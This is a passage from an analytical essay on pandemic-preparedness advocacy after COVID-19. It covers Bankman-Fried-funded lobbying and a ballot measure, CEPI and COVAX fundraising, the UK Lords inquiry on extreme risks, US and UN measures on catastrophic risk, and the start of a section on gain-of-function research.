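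Spending fatigue is a weaker explanation for what happened in 2021. Democrats were still trying to pass a bill worth trillions of dollars, and within days of the reports that they might cut $25 billion from preparedness, a Senate committee voted to add $25 billion to the Pentagon's budget. Fatigue better explains why later attempts failed. In March 2022 Biden asked for $22.5 billion for vaccines, tests and treatments for COVID-19, which was still killing Americans. The Nation's *Congress Drags Its Feet on Funding Covid Care* reports that Democrats reduced this to $15.6 billion and then removed it from a $1.5 trillion spending bill. Republicans had insisted on paying for it with unspent relief money, and many members objected to taking that money from their states. After Congress refused to fund the COVID-19 response, it was unlikely to fund preparedness for future pandemics.

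Manchin rejected the reconciliation bill for reasons unrelated to pandemics, so the advocates would have received nothing even if they had kept all $30 billion in it. That was bad luck, but their weak position mattered again in 2022, when Democrats chose what to rescue from the failed bill and left preparedness out.

### The ballot in California

Guarding Against Pandemics also sought public money outside Congress. Its first attempt was in Denver, where it spent hundreds of thousands of dollars collecting signatures for a higher marijuana sales tax that would have raised up to $7 million a year for pandemic research. Voice Media Group reported that people in the marijuana industry had no idea what the initiative was really about. Denver voters rejected the measure in November 2021.

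The group's California measure was far bigger. It would have added 0.75 percentage points to the state tax on income above $5 million for ten years, and state analysts expected it to raise $500 million to $1.5 billion a year. At the top of that range, it would have raised $15 billion over the decade, as much as the White House had requested in September 2021. Half would have gone to a new institute for detecting and preventing pandemics, a quarter to public health programs and a quarter to schools, for improvements such as better ventilation.

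Sam Bankman-Fried's trading firm gave $12 million to Guarding Against Pandemics, which passed the same amount to the campaign, according to the Los Angeles Times' *What's the fate of California's pandemic preparedness ballot measure* (2023). Open Philanthropy's political arm gave $10 million. Several medical and public health organizations endorsed the measure, but none donated. Nearly all the money therefore came from two effective altruist fortunes.

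The campaign collected more than a million signatures, enough to qualify for the November 2022 ballot. But Governor Gavin Newsom, who was running for reelection, told the campaign through an intermediary that he did not want a tax increase on the same ballot, as Politico reported in *The Last Trace of Sam Bankman-Fried’s Political Ambitions* (2024). Inflation had also made any new tax harder to sell to voters. KFF Health News' *California’s Public Health Tax Is Dead for the Year* reports that the backers deliberately missed the deadline, which moved the measure to 2024. The delay was probably wise, because that November Californians rejected a similar tax on the rich to fund electric vehicles after Newsom campaigned against it.

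The campaign did not survive the delay, because FTX went bankrupt that same month. By the end of 2023 the campaign had $78 left. Open Philanthropy could easily have afforded to keep funding the measure but declined, so the loss of Bankman-Fried's money was not the only problem. Max Henderson, the former Google executive who led the campaign, told Politico that the public had turned sharply against pandemic prevention and wanted to forget. In June 2024 the governor's office negotiated an agreement with the measure's backers to drop it, according to CalMatters' *Last-minute deal-making on measures*, and the California Secretary of State announced the withdrawal.

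### Protect Our Future and the Oregon primary

The brothers also tried to elect a few members of Congress who would put pandemics first. Sam did this through Protect Our Future, a PAC that could accept unlimited donations because it did not give money directly to candidates. He supplied $27 million of the roughly $28.5 million it raised for the 2022 elections, according to The Star News Network (2022), a partisan site that cites federal records.

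The best-known beneficiary was Carrick Flynn, an effective altruist who ran in the Democratic primary for a House seat in Oregon. He had more than $11 million in outside support, an extraordinary sum for a newcomer in a primary, but lost to Andrea Salinas, who went on to win the seat. Bankman-Fried had therefore spent millions against someone who would soon be voting on federal budgets. The spending had annoyed other Democrats too. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona congressman who had received a donation from Bankman-Fried, told reporters that he had used it to support Salinas and thought he had paid it back, according to Blockworks.

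Protect Our Future had better results in Los Angeles County, where groups linked to Bankman-Fried spent about $2.4 million on two House races. Both of their candidates, Robert Garcia and Sydney Kamlager, won easily, according to the Los Angeles Times (2022). The money probably made little difference, since the margins were wide and Garcia was already the mayor of Long Beach. It could still have earned some goodwill, because both had said they would make pandemic preparedness a priority, but two new House members could not revive a $30 billion program.

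### Access without an appropriation

Sam Bankman-Fried's money clearly bought access. He became the second-largest Democratic donor of the 2022 elections, and congressional staff often saw him around the Capitol. Guarding Against Pandemics worked from a $3.3 million townhouse nearby. Digital Money Box's *FTX Donations to Early Covid-19 Researchers Raise Questions of Propaganda* reports that he also met senior Biden officials, and that the White House later said they had discussed pandemic prevention. The site is a weak source, but such meetings would be normal for so large a donor.

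It is harder to say how much of this access had to do with pandemics. In October 2022 Sam invited about six Democratic Senate aides to the townhouse for drinks and urged them to support a cryptocurrency regulation bill that would have helped FTX. Gabe came by at the end and thanked them for their help on pandemic preparedness, according to a *Washington Post* article that Stars and Stripes reprinted. The pandemic work made Sam look public-spirited while he lobbied for his business, but it may also have led some aides to wonder which he cared about more.

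COVID-19 gave the brothers a cause that politicians were happy to discuss, but any donor who spent this much would have gotten meetings. Their access is therefore weak evidence that effective altruists gained standing by being right. Frieden, the local health officials' association and the other signatories of the June letter wanted much the same thing, had no billionaire behind them, and got the same result.

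The lobbyists' access did not secure the appropriation, partly because most of the people they met already agreed with them. The White House had proposed the $30 billion, and Patty Murray, who chaired the Senate's health committee, was pushing for all of it. The obstacle was Manchin's limit on the size of the bill, and he had no particular objection to vaccines. To protect their item, the advocates needed to make cutting it painful, but they had chosen to avoid public pressure and had not yet spent much on elections. Sam's $27 million reached Protect Our Future between February and June 2022, after the reconciliation bill had failed.

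In 2022, Theodore Schleifer of the news site Puck, quoted on the Election Law Blog, judged that the lobbying had "basically failed." The attempt was still sensible. Sam Bankman-Fried spent about $39 million on the California measure and Protect Our Future, less than the total of Open Philanthropy's four big grants to CHS and NTI before the pandemic. Even a 1% chance of winning $30 billion for preparedness would be worth $300 million in expected public spending. The worse mistake was relying so heavily on Bankman-Fried, because his money turned out to belong largely to his customers.

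His fall also hurt people who had nothing to do with FTX's fraud. Many leaders in pandemic preparedness had taken money from FTX's funders or were asking for it, according to the *Washington Post*'s "Before FTX collapse, founder poured millions into pandemic prevention", as quoted by the Independent Institute, a libertarian think tank. Guarding Against Pandemics, among the hardest hit, ended its lobbying contracts in Congress, and by June 2024 its federal campaign committee had raised no money since October 26, 2022.

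## CEPI and its backers

While Congress was cutting the White House's plan for a vaccine within 100 days, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) was asking governments around the world for money to reach the same goal. Like the think tanks, CEPI's founders warned of epidemics years before COVID-19, but they were governments and large health charities, and they spent their money on making vaccines. CEPI's gains from COVID-19 are not gains for effective altruism. Open Philanthropy was not among its first donors, and when some effective altruists later discussed online which groups had done well in the pandemic, one suggested CEPI as an outside organization that their community might start to support.

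### Vaccines that nobody would buy

CEPI grew out of the Ebola epidemic that killed more than 11,000 people in West Africa between 2014 and 2016. Scientists had developed promising Ebola vaccines years earlier, but companies had little reason to pay for human trials of a product they might never sell. *The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) and the Partnerships* (Halabi, Gostin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the idea of a common fund had long circulated and gained momentum at a WHO meeting in Oslo in October 2015. Four expert reviews of the epidemic also called for a new way to develop such vaccines.

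The governments of India and Norway founded CEPI with the Gates Foundation, Wellcome and the World Economic Forum, and launched it at Davos in January 2017. Bill Gates said there that an epidemic was "the most likely thing to cause, say, 10 million excess deaths" (Fortune, 2017). CEPI (2017) announced $460 million in initial pledges, almost half of what it sought for its first five years. Japan promised $125 million, Norway about $120 million, and the Gates Foundation and Wellcome $100 million each. Germany began with about $11 million, and India had not yet decided how much to give.

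Only a large trial among people at risk of infection can show that a vaccine works, and for a rare disease that usually means waiting for an outbreak. CEPI pays for the earlier steps before an outbreak starts. In 2018, for example, it promised the American company Inovio up to $56 million for vaccines against Lassa fever and MERS, a coronavirus disease that kills about a third of the people known to have caught it. The money was to cover the first two phases of human trials and a stockpile of doses, so that the final trial could start as soon as an outbreak did. CEPI first aimed to have two vaccine candidates ready for a final trial against each of three diseases: MERS, Lassa and Nipah.

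This approach works only for known diseases. For unknown ones, CEPI funded vaccine platforms, which keep the same basic components and take a new genetic or protein sequence for each germ. CEPI hoped that a platform could get from a germ's genetic sequence to the first human tests in 16 weeks.

### January 2020

Chinese scientists published the new coronavirus's sequence on January 11, 2020. Nine days later Stéphane Bancel, the chief executive of Moderna, emailed CEPI to ask for about a million dollars. According to CEPI's *Pandemic speed* (2025), CEPI's chief executive, Richard Hatchett, answered favorably within seven minutes, and the money paid for Moderna's first test batches. On January 23, when there were 581 confirmed cases worldwide, CEPI (2020) announced vaccine projects with Moderna, Inovio and the University of Queensland. CEPI could move quickly because it had cash in hand and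 already had contracts with two of the three developers. The Oxford forecasters sought less money for their warning system than Moderna had requested, but never got it.

Moderna would probably have made its vaccine anyway. Its scientists were already working on one, the NIH helped design the vaccine and ran the first trial, and the American government soon put in billions of dollars. CEPI's grant may have saved days or weeks, which was still well worth the money. The other two January projects never produced an approved vaccine. Queensland abandoned its candidate because it caused false positives on HIV tests.

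CEPI's older investment in Oxford University probably mattered more. It had paid for work on vaccines for MERS, Lassa and Nipah that used ChAdOx1, a weakened chimpanzee virus that carries a gene from the target germ into human cells. The MERS work in particular let Oxford switch quickly to COVID-19. By January 2022, 2.5 billion doses of the resulting vaccine, which Oxford developed with AstraZeneca, had gone to 170 countries. About two-thirds of the doses were for poorer countries. Halabi and colleagues cite an estimate that the vaccine saved six million lives in its first year.

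The article may give CEPI too much credit, since it grew out of a review that relied on CEPI's documents and interviews with its people. Oxford also had other funders. But no project that Open Philanthropy funded before 2020 is known to have affected the pandemic nearly as much as CEPI did. CEPI eventually spent more than $1.5 billion on 14 COVID-19 vaccines, and seven of them received approval in at least one country.

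### COVAX

In April 2020 CEPI, WHO, UNICEF and Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries, set up COVAX to share COVID-19 vaccines worldwide. Nobody knew then which vaccines would work, so rich countries were supposed to buy through COVAX because its large pool of candidates would protect them if some failed. Their orders would give COVAX bargaining power, and donors would pay for doses for 92 poorer countries. CEPI brought the candidates, and its larger contracts gave COVAX the first chance to buy any doses CEPI's money had helped produce.

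COVAX aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but had shipped about 1.1 billion by mid-January 2022. Rich governments had mostly bought directly from manufacturers. By March 2021 the United States alone had bought more than a billion doses, all for Americans. RTI International's *Evaluation of COVAX Facility and AMC and COVAX Pillar Delivery Efforts* (2025) found that COVAX's supply before 2022 had also depended heavily on a single source. COVAX was relying on the Serum Institute of India for much of its early supply when India restricted exports during a severe COVID-19 wave in the spring of 2021.

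India, one of CEPI's founders, and Germany, one of its first donors, both moved to secure vaccines for their own people. Having governments as members brought CEPI money but did not make those governments share vaccines when their own voters wanted them.

CEPI had little leverage over large companies either. It got its best terms from universities and small biotechnology firms, while Pfizer, Merck and Sanofi preferred to deal with rich governments, which offered more money with fewer conditions. The campaign group Public Citizen thinks CEPI could have been tougher. The group's *Covax's Choices* (2020) reports that on January 17, 2020, CEPI's own advisers asked for an access policy "that has teeth." In return for its grant, Moderna agreed to work out a plan for sharing its vaccine if CEPI later gave it fuller funding, but the two never signed that second agreement. In a later *Letter to CEPI*,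 the group argued that firmer terms at the start might have given more people access to Moderna's vaccine. That is possible, but a company about to receive billions from Washington could easily have refused a million dollars that came with firmer conditions.

Even so, COVAX supplied 74% of all doses in the poorest countries, according to RTI International. By the end of 2023 it had delivered almost 1.8 billion doses to the countries it subsidized, where 57% of people had completed a first course of vaccination. But in low-income countries only 36% had received even one dose. CEPI cites an estimate that COVAX saved 2.7 million lives.

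### A popular goal and a smaller budget

CEPI came out of the emergency with a much more ambitious target. Before the pandemic, it had hoped to start human tests within 16 weeks of getting a pathogen's genetic sequence. Its 100 Days Mission aims to have a vaccine ready for approval in less time than that. The G7 adopted the goal at its June 2021 summit in Britain, and CEPI (2026) also lists the G20's leaders as supporters. CHS and NTI had no proposal that so many heads of government endorsed.

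These leaders could endorse the goal without funding it. In March 2022, CEPI asked donors for $3.5 billion to pursue it over five years, and they pledged less than half of that. Hatchett told Devex, a news site that covers aid, that he had expected only a partial down payment. Some likely donors were not ready to announce anything, and several countries had pledged for less than the full five years. Even so, CEPI could hardly have asked at a better time, two years into a pandemic that had killed millions and just after vaccines had saved millions more.

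| Fundraising round | Sought | Raised |
|---|---|---|
| First five years, from 2017 | $1 billion | $460 million at launch, over $750 million by January 2020 |
| March 2022 summit | $3.5 billion | Just over $1.5 billion |
| For 2027–2031 | $2.5 billion | About $340 million in pledges announced in May and September 2026 |

CEPI puts the cost of its 2027–2031 plan at $3.6 billion. According to Devex, it already had $1.1 billion of this in early pledges and money carried over from backers such as the Gates Foundation and Wellcome. In May 2026, CEPI announced pledges of €73.7 million from the European Union and $12 million from Singapore. In September, Britain offered up to $134 million, Norway offered $106 million, and Ethiopia said it would keep contributing. Norway's pledge was a billion kroner, the same amount it had planned to give in 2017, but worth a good deal less after nine years of inflation.

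Even holding steady was an achievement by then, because rich countries were cutting foreign aid. When Gavi held its own pledging summit in June 2025, the Trump administration confirmed that it would stop funding the alliance, and Britain and Norway reduced their pledges. The Center for Global Development's *Mind the Gap* reports that Gavi secured a little over $9 billion of the $11.9 billion it wanted.

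CEPI's pitch to donors has also moved somewhat closer to effective altruists' concerns. In 2017 it spoke about Ebola, Zika and other natural diseases, but the threats it wants to address under its new plan include risks from AI, according to Devex. Coefficient Giving made a similar argument in its 2026 call for biosecurity proposals. The change probably has more to do with recent progress in AI than with COVID-19.

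In 2026 an epidemic of Bundibugyo virus, a relative of the virus behind the West African epidemic, struck the Democratic Republic of the Congo and showed how far off the 100-day goal still was. CEPI was already calling the outbreak deeply concerning on May 19. By September 13, 117 days later, more than 3,500 people had died and no vaccine had been licensed, according to CEPI's *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling* (2026). CEPI was backing five candidates, but the fifth, added in late August, had not yet reached human trials (CEPI's *African Bundibugyo ebolavirus vaccine candidate to be advanced to clinical trials*, 2026).

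The 100-day plan depends on earlier research into related viruses, and donors had not paid for all of it. But scientists had identified the Bundibugyo strain of Ebola in 2007, and CEPI had said at its launch that it would look into vaccines for several Ebola strains.

### Farrar and Gates

Jeremy Farrar, who ran Wellcome when it helped to found CEPI, became WHO's chief scientist in 2023 (University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Jeremy Farrar leaves top job at Wellcome Trust to become chief scientist* (2022)). The pandemic had made him one of Britain's best-known scientists and may well have helped him get the job. But he had led a research unit in Vietnam for 17 years and Wellcome for almost ten, so he would have been a strong candidate without the pandemic.

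Farrar's move from Wellcome to WHO may not have given him more influence. Wellcome is one of the largest private funders of biosecurity and answers to no government. WHO depends on its member states, and it cut about a quarter of its staff and reduced its planned two-year budget from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion after the United States withdrew. According to Health Policy Watch, Farrar became an assistant director-general responsible for health promotion and disease prevention in May 2025, while Chikwe Ihekweazu took charge of health emergencies, the agency's largest department.

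Farrar left WHO at the end of September 2026. The agency said he had reached retirement age, but insiders said he had resigned and was frustrated with the director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus (Health Policy Watch's *High-Profile Departures Shake Up WHO Leadership, ‘Controversial’ Appointee Returns*). Tedros had reportedly offered to extend his contract. People had mentioned Farrar as a possible successor to Tedros, but he said he was not interested. He joined PATH, a nonprofit that develops health technology for poor countries, to run its work in Asia, the Middle East and Europe (Health Policy Watch's *Jeremy Farrar Joins Global Health Non-Profit PATH Following Unexpected Departure From WHO*).

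Gates had warned about epidemics to a far larger audience than any think tank could reach, but he too failed to get the institution he wanted most. In his 2022 book *How to Prevent the Next Pandemic*, he proposed a permanent team of about 3,000 people, run by WHO, to watch for outbreaks and help countries practice stopping them. He estimated it would cost about $1 billion a year. Governments did not fund such a team. WHO started a Global Health Emergency Corps in 2023, which Gates welcomed, but it mostly connects and trains people who work for their own governments. After its recent cuts, WHO can't afford to hire 3,000 more people.

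### Why CEPI gained more than the think tanks

COVID-19 brought CEPI more money than it brought CHS or NTI. CEPI raised about $750 million in its first three years, then spent twice that on COVID-19 vaccines alone. Open Philanthropy's giving to biosecurity stayed roughly level over the same period.

CEPI's foresight does not explain its funding well, because the think tanks had given much the same warning. If donors mainly rewarded foresight, CEPI should also have come closer to its fundraising target in 2022.

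CEPI's ability to act on its warning probably mattered more. A government desperate for vaccines in 2020 could give CEPI $100 million and expect factories and trials in return, while CHS could offer mostly advice. This also fits the timing, since donors gave generously when there was something urgent to buy and much less when CEPI asked them to prepare for the next pandemic.

CEPI's ties to governments have probably helped it to keep going since then. Norway helped to found CEPI and was still funding it nine years later, and officials find it easier to renew a program already in their budget than to start a new one. But WHO counts almost every country in the world as a member and also runs large programs of its own, and its biggest donor still left.

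CEPI had all of these advantages at once, so nobody can measure them separately. Open Philanthropy could not easily have copied CEPI. Its four big grants to CHS and NTI totaled less than CEPI offered Inovio for two vaccines.

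## Existential-risk researchers in Britain, Congress and the United Nations

While CEPI asked governments to pay for vaccines, existential-risk researchers at Oxford and Cambridge wanted them to plan for extreme risks of every kind, including disasters that had never happened. COVID-19 gave the researchers an unusually good argument, because British officials had ranked a pandemic among the gravest dangers for a decade and still had not prepared well. The researchers got their fullest hearing in Britain, where some of their allies had started trying to influence Parliament before the pandemic.

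### A club for future generations

An all-party parliamentary group is an informal club for British legislators who share an interest. It has no powers and no public money, so charities or companies often pay for its staff. In a paper republished as a book chapter, Jones, O'Brien and Ryan (2024) proposed such a group for future generations as a step toward a formal select committee. Cambridge students set up the group in October 2017 with help from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER).

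*APPG for Future Generations Impact Report 2020 − 2021* (Brian and Hilton, 2021) puts the group's costs at £63,500 for the 13 months to June 2021, which paid for fewer than two full-time staff. The money came from the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, both of which fund existential-risk work. Membership rose from 23 legislators in March 2019 to 108 in June 2021, though about 13 attended a typical event. The group mainly campaigned for a law requiring ministers to take account of future generations, but Parliament never passed it.

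The staff claimed two other successes in Westminster. One was a House of Lords inquiry into how Britain assesses and plans for risks, which the House agreed to in April 2020, soon after the first lockdown began. Founders Pledge's *All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations* credits the group with helping Martin Rees, the CSER co-founder who had bet on a biological disaster, to call for the inquiry. Founders Pledge was recommending the group to donors, so it is not a neutral source. But in a Lords debate, *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)* (2023), a government minister confirmed Rees's part, saying he had fathered the resulting report, "or perhaps grandfathered" it. The plan for a committee was older than COVID-19, but the pandemic probably made it easier to approve.

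The other success was the government's promise, in its March 2021 review of defense and foreign policy, "to review our approach to risk assessment". Sam Hilton, who ran the group's secretariat, had written a paper on what Britain should learn from COVID-19. Cabinet Office staff privately told him in November 2020 that they would review their methods, and the deputy national security adviser later thanked him by letter for his contribution. Brian and Hilton estimated a 67% chance that the government would not have made the promise without them. They also admitted that it had been suspiciously easy, and that they might have asked for something officials already planned to do.

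Officials' accounts suggest the same. Roger Hargreaves, who ran the government's emergency planning secretariat, told the Lords inquiry that finding independent experts to challenge the risk assessment was probably the top priority for the next round. In the Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022), ministers said they had separately identified many of the improvements that the Lords wanted. Governments often say this about good advice, but Hargreaves's testimony supports the claim because he gave it before the committee had recommended anything. The 67% figure is therefore probably too high.

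### The Lords inquiry

CSER had people both on the inquiry's 12-member committee and among its witnesses. Rees sat on the committee, as did Des Browne, a former defense secretary who was a CSER affiliate and vice-chair of NTI. CSER sent written evidence, and two of its staff, Catherine Rhodes and Simon Beard, testified. The committee later cited Beard's advice that studies of future risks should be open to challenge (CSER). Cassidy Nelson of the Future of Humanity Institute told members that the technology for engineering a biological weapon was advancing rapidly. These three were among 85 witnesses, most of whom came from government, business, the emergency services and other universities.

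The resulting report, the House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), harshly criticised a system that other countries had admired. In 2017, the government's public risk register had suggested that a new infectious disease might kill up to 100 people in Britain. When the House of Lords (2023) debated the report, the committee's chair, Lord Arbuthnot, put deaths from COVID-19 at 211,000. Planners had prepared for a pandemic, but of influenza, which they expected could kill up to 750,000 people.

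The method was part of the trouble. Each department described a "reasonable worst case" for the risks it was responsible for, then estimated how likely and how damaging it would be. Officials mostly looked only two years ahead, which made rare disasters look negligible. A disaster with a 1% chance of happening each year has about a 2% chance within two years, but a 26% chance within thirty. The committee found that the system was biased against rare disasters.

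Treasury rules had a similar effect. When officials compare the costs and benefits of a project, they reduce the value of later benefits, normally by 3.5% a year. A billion pounds of damage avoided in thirty years therefore counts as about £360 million today. Witnesses thought this was a poor way to judge spending that works like insurance. The committee cited research finding that spending on disaster prevention saves about four times its cost on average.

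Oliver Letwin, a former cabinet minister, told the committee that a minister for resilience would not help. He said the Treasury would underfund the new minister, as it had everyone else, because no one of that rank could make a prime minister spend on something that was not happening. The committee accepted this and asked instead for an independent Office for Preparedness and Resilience, led by a chief risk officer, which would set standards and audit departments. It also wanted a target for resilience spending, based on what the new office found necessary.

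The committee had moved some way from existential risk by then. Its report included a short section on "bioterror and bio-error", the phrase from Rees's bet, but its main advice was to build general resilience rather than try to predict each disaster. General resilience helps with floods, power cuts and solar storms but does much less to stop someone from engineering a pandemic. One member told the House of Lords that he had joined hoping to tackle extreme and existential risks from new technology, but had found that planners rarely thought beyond two years. Rees said in the same debate that the country was still in denial about a range of new "mega-threats" (House of Lords).

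### What the British government adopted

Hilton later checked what had become of his group's successes, which advocates rarely do. Writing online as weeatquince (2025), in *APPG for Future Generations past impact review and personal retrospective*, he found real but gradual improvement, mostly in how officials assess risks. His findings and the government's own announcements give this picture:

| What the Lords committee wanted | What the government had done by the end of 2025 |
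|---|---|
| Independent office led by a chief risk officer | No such office; a head of resilience in the Cabinet Office, without statutory powers |
| Spending target for resilience | No public change to spending rules |
| Assessment of longer-term risks | Five-year horizon for some risks, up from two |
| More outside challenge | A promise in 2023 with no visible result, and another in July 2025 |
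| A ministerial committee on resilience | A new subcommittee of the National Security Council |
| Yearly debate in Parliament | A first annual statement by a minister in December 2023 |

The government mostly adopted the changes that cost little and left ministers in control. It did not create the independent office or set the spending target, which might have forced it to spend money. In July 2024 the official inquiry into Britain's handling of COVID-19, which had far more staff and publicity than the Lords committee, also recommended an independent statutory body for emergency planning. It is hardly surprising that the existential-risk researchers failed to get such a body when an inquiry of that size had to ask for one again three years later.

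Hilton lowered his estimate of the group's effect. In 2021 he and Brian had rated the review of risk assessment as a high-impact change and claimed 85% of the credit due to anyone outside government. In 2025 he rated the review and the Lords inquiry together as medium-impact and claimed 50%, because other groups had done much of the later work. A Scottish plan for a future generations commissioner, which the group had also counted as a success, had still not produced a commissioner. The early estimate of one major policy success for every £35,000 spent now looks much too generous, though the group was very good value if it made even a small difference to national planning.

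### *Future Proof* and the Biological Security Strategy

The most important of the other groups was the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank that advises the government on extreme risks. In June 2021 it published *Future Proof*, by Toby Ord of the Future of Humanity Institute and CLTR's founders, Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther. *Future Proof* recommended that the government make one body responsible for preparing for all biological threats, appoint a chief risk officer, have skeptics regularly attack its plans, and create an institute to study extreme risks. Six months later the Lords committee also recommended a chief risk officer, although several of its witnesses had been asking for something similar.

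Brian and Hilton reported that Penny Mordaunt, then a Cabinet Office minister, mentioned CSER and the Future of Humanity Institute in a speech on resilience, and they thought she had borrowed main themes from *Future Proof*. They were less sure that their own group had influenced her. Her mention of these two small institutes is good evidence that they had access, but weaker evidence that they changed what she did.

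CLTR also claims some credit for the Biological Security Strategy the government published in June 2023. The strategy covers natural outbreaks, accidents and deliberate attacks. It promised a system for tracking biological threats in real time, a network to detect outbreaks, and a lead minister who would report to Parliament. CLTR's claim is plausible because it had pressed for much of this and had expert staff who could help officials with the details. But Britain had published its first such strategy in 2018, a joint parliamentary committee had examined biosecurity during the pandemic, and almost any government would have updated the strategy after COVID-19.

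The government said it was spending about £1.5 billion a year on biological security, but this was mostly for existing work. In June 2025 it announced £1 billion for a National Biosecurity Centre, to rebuild its animal disease laboratories in Surrey, which were in poor condition. Although the centre sounds like what *Future Proof* had asked for, farmers can claim at least as much credit for the decision as existential-risk researchers can. Ord has since judged that spending on biodefense remains weak.

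AI got new money sooner. In 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release, the government put £100 million into a taskforce that became its AI Security Institute. Hilton found it odd that Britain was funding AI safety research while its public risk register still left out AI catastrophes.

### Easy influence and reluctant funders

Hilton's experience during the pandemic led him to believe that influencing policy was easy, effective and neglected. He had written one paper for officials and found them willing to improve. In 2020 he knew of nobody else who had switched to working on policy lessons from COVID-19. When American effective altruists said that their efforts had achieved almost nothing, he wondered whether he had been lucky, Britain was easier to influence, or the Americans had used worse methods or done less than they thought.

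He was also one of the main critics of how slowly this work came. In 2021 he wrote that he could have imagined the whole community spending a year or two on policy for catastrophic risks, and that it had done much less. CSER was only starting a project on the lessons of COVID-19. SoGive's founder had proposed a citizens' campaign called No More Pandemics, which had no funding at the time and had suspended operations by October 2022. The optimism and the complaint are consistent, since officials can be open to advice that few people are offering. But both come largely from one man, who was seeking money to do more of this work himself.

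Hilton blamed funders for part of the delay. In *Some concerns about policy work funding and the Long Term Future Fund* (2022), he listed five applicants he had thought competent whose policy projects the fund had turned down. He thought its managers worried too much about what a project might do wrong and too little about missing an opportunity like COVID-19. They also consulted outside experts, and he feared that if each expert objected to different projects, hardly any would be funded.

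The fund's managers replied to him publicly. Asya Bergal, who led the fund, confirmed that she set a much higher bar for projects that deal with policymakers than for policy research, because a clumsy group could promote harmful policies, make an issue partisan, give officials a bad impression of everyone who cares about the long-term future, or discourage a better group from starting later. She said the fund had made three grants for work with policymakers in the previous year, and that many of the proposals it rejected would have achieved little even if they had succeeded. Oliver Habryka, the manager most skeptical of policy work, could not think of any real policy successes for the long-term future. He added that nearly all policy applicants ask the fund not to publish their grants, so the public record understates how often it funds such work.

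Another participant answered that bad proposals seldom get far, because many other lobbyists and officials have to agree before they become law. He also pointed out that Carrick Flynn's campaign for Congress had been a much bigger political risk than any of these projects, and had not made concern for the long-term future a partisan issue.

The parliamentary group's later history partly supports each side. Hilton cut his hours in early 2021 after failing to raise enough money for more research, just as the government was promising to review its methods. By 2023 one person was doing nearly all the work. When she had a family emergency in early 2024, there was no money for a replacement, and the group lapsed that March. She revived it in November 2025. With steadier funding it would probably have survived. But it had also moved toward defense and the future of Ukraine, and Hilton conceded that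 effective altruist donors may for a time have paid for work that did not match their interests. The group has yet to publish its inquiry into long-term policymaking, which heard from former ministers and heads of the civil service.

### Existential risk in American law

Congress went further than Parliament by writing existential risk into law. Senators Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, introduced the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in June 2022. Congress included a version of it in the annual defense policy act, which President Biden signed that December. The act defines existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction, and global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that could significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale.

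Portman and Peters had first proposed a committee of officials from across the government. The final version gave the work to the secretary of homeland security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). They had a year to send Congress an assessment of these risks over the next 30 years, which they must repeat every ten years. It had to cover pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change and new technologies. Officials then had 180 days to plan how to keep Americans supplied with food, water, shelter and other basic needs after a catastrophe, and another year to test the plan in a national exercise.

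A research center that RAND runs for the Department of Homeland Security carried out the assessment. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues published it as *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* in October 2024, about ten months after the law's deadline. They judged that global catastrophic risk had been growing and would probably keep growing over the next decade. They attributed the increase to human activity, which was raising the risk from pandemics, nuclear weapons, climate change and AI, and said the danger from asteroids and volcanoes was not rising. AI was the new technology that concerned them most. Jason Matheny was RAND's president by then, but the center had worked for the department since 2016, so it could easily have received the assignment without him.

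How much existential-risk researchers contributed to the law is unclear. Its definitions and list of dangers closely match their writing, so whoever drafted it had probably read some of their work. COVID-19 may explain why the bill passed in 2022, and why two senators from different parties were willing to sponsor it. The bill was also easy to support, since it required a report, a plan and an exercise but created no program to make any of the disasters less likely. In the same year, Democrats left pandemic preparedness out of the Inflation Reduction Act.

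The plan and the exercise were harder to get than the report because they depended on FEMA. In January 2025, three months after RAND published its assessment, President Trump suggested abolishing the agency.

### The United Nations

In September 2020, during the pandemic, the UN's member states asked Secretary-General António Guterres how they should respond to present and future challenges. He answered a year later with *Our Common Agenda*, which discusses existential risk and makes many proposals that effective altruists liked. He proposed a declaration on future generations, a special envoy to represent them, a regular report on global risks, and an "emergency platform" to bring governments together quickly in a global crisis.

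Existential-risk researchers had some access to the UN. Ord contributed a piece on existential risks to the UN Development Programme's main report of 2020, and Hilton's group spoke to UN staff in June 2021. But Brian and Hilton called their role negligible and thought that Guterres would have made the same proposals without them. Their willingness to say so makes their claims about Britain a little more believable.

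Governments accepted the language of existential risk more readily than Guterres's proposals. At a summit in September 2024, a year later than he had wanted, they adopted the Pact for the Future and the declaration on future generations, neither of which is legally binding. The pact's opening warns of "rising catastrophic and existential risks, many caused by the choices we make." Some governments had worried that an emergency platform would give the secretary-general too much power, so the pact only asks him to consider how to improve the UN's response to global shocks within his existing authority. The declaration only takes note of his proposal for an envoy.

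The UN published its first global risk report in 2025. The pact and the declaration provided no dedicated funding, and by then the organization was short of cash and planning to cut thousands of jobs.

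## Controls on virus research, synthetic DNA and biological uses of AI

The biosecurity specialists whom effective altruists funded also wanted controls that, unlike a risk assessment, might stop someone from making a dangerous germ: closer oversight of experiments that make viruses more dangerous, and checks on orders for synthetic DNA. These rules cost the government little, so they never had to compete for money as the $30 billion for preparedness did. By the end of 2026 the United States had tightened both controls, and on virus research it had gone further than most of the specialists had asked.

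### The fight over risky virus research

In this dispute, "gain-of-function research" means experiments that may make a pathogen more transmissible or more deadly. The argument intensified in 2011, when scientists learned that researchers in two NIH-supported studies had altered bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Bird flu rarely infects people, but it has killed about half of those known to have caught it.

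The government's biosecurity advisory board first recommended leaving key details out of the published papers, then changed its mind, according to *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* in The New Atlantis. David Relman, a microbiologist on the board, still thought publication was too risky. Francis Collins, who ran the NIH, and Anthony Fauci supported publishing.

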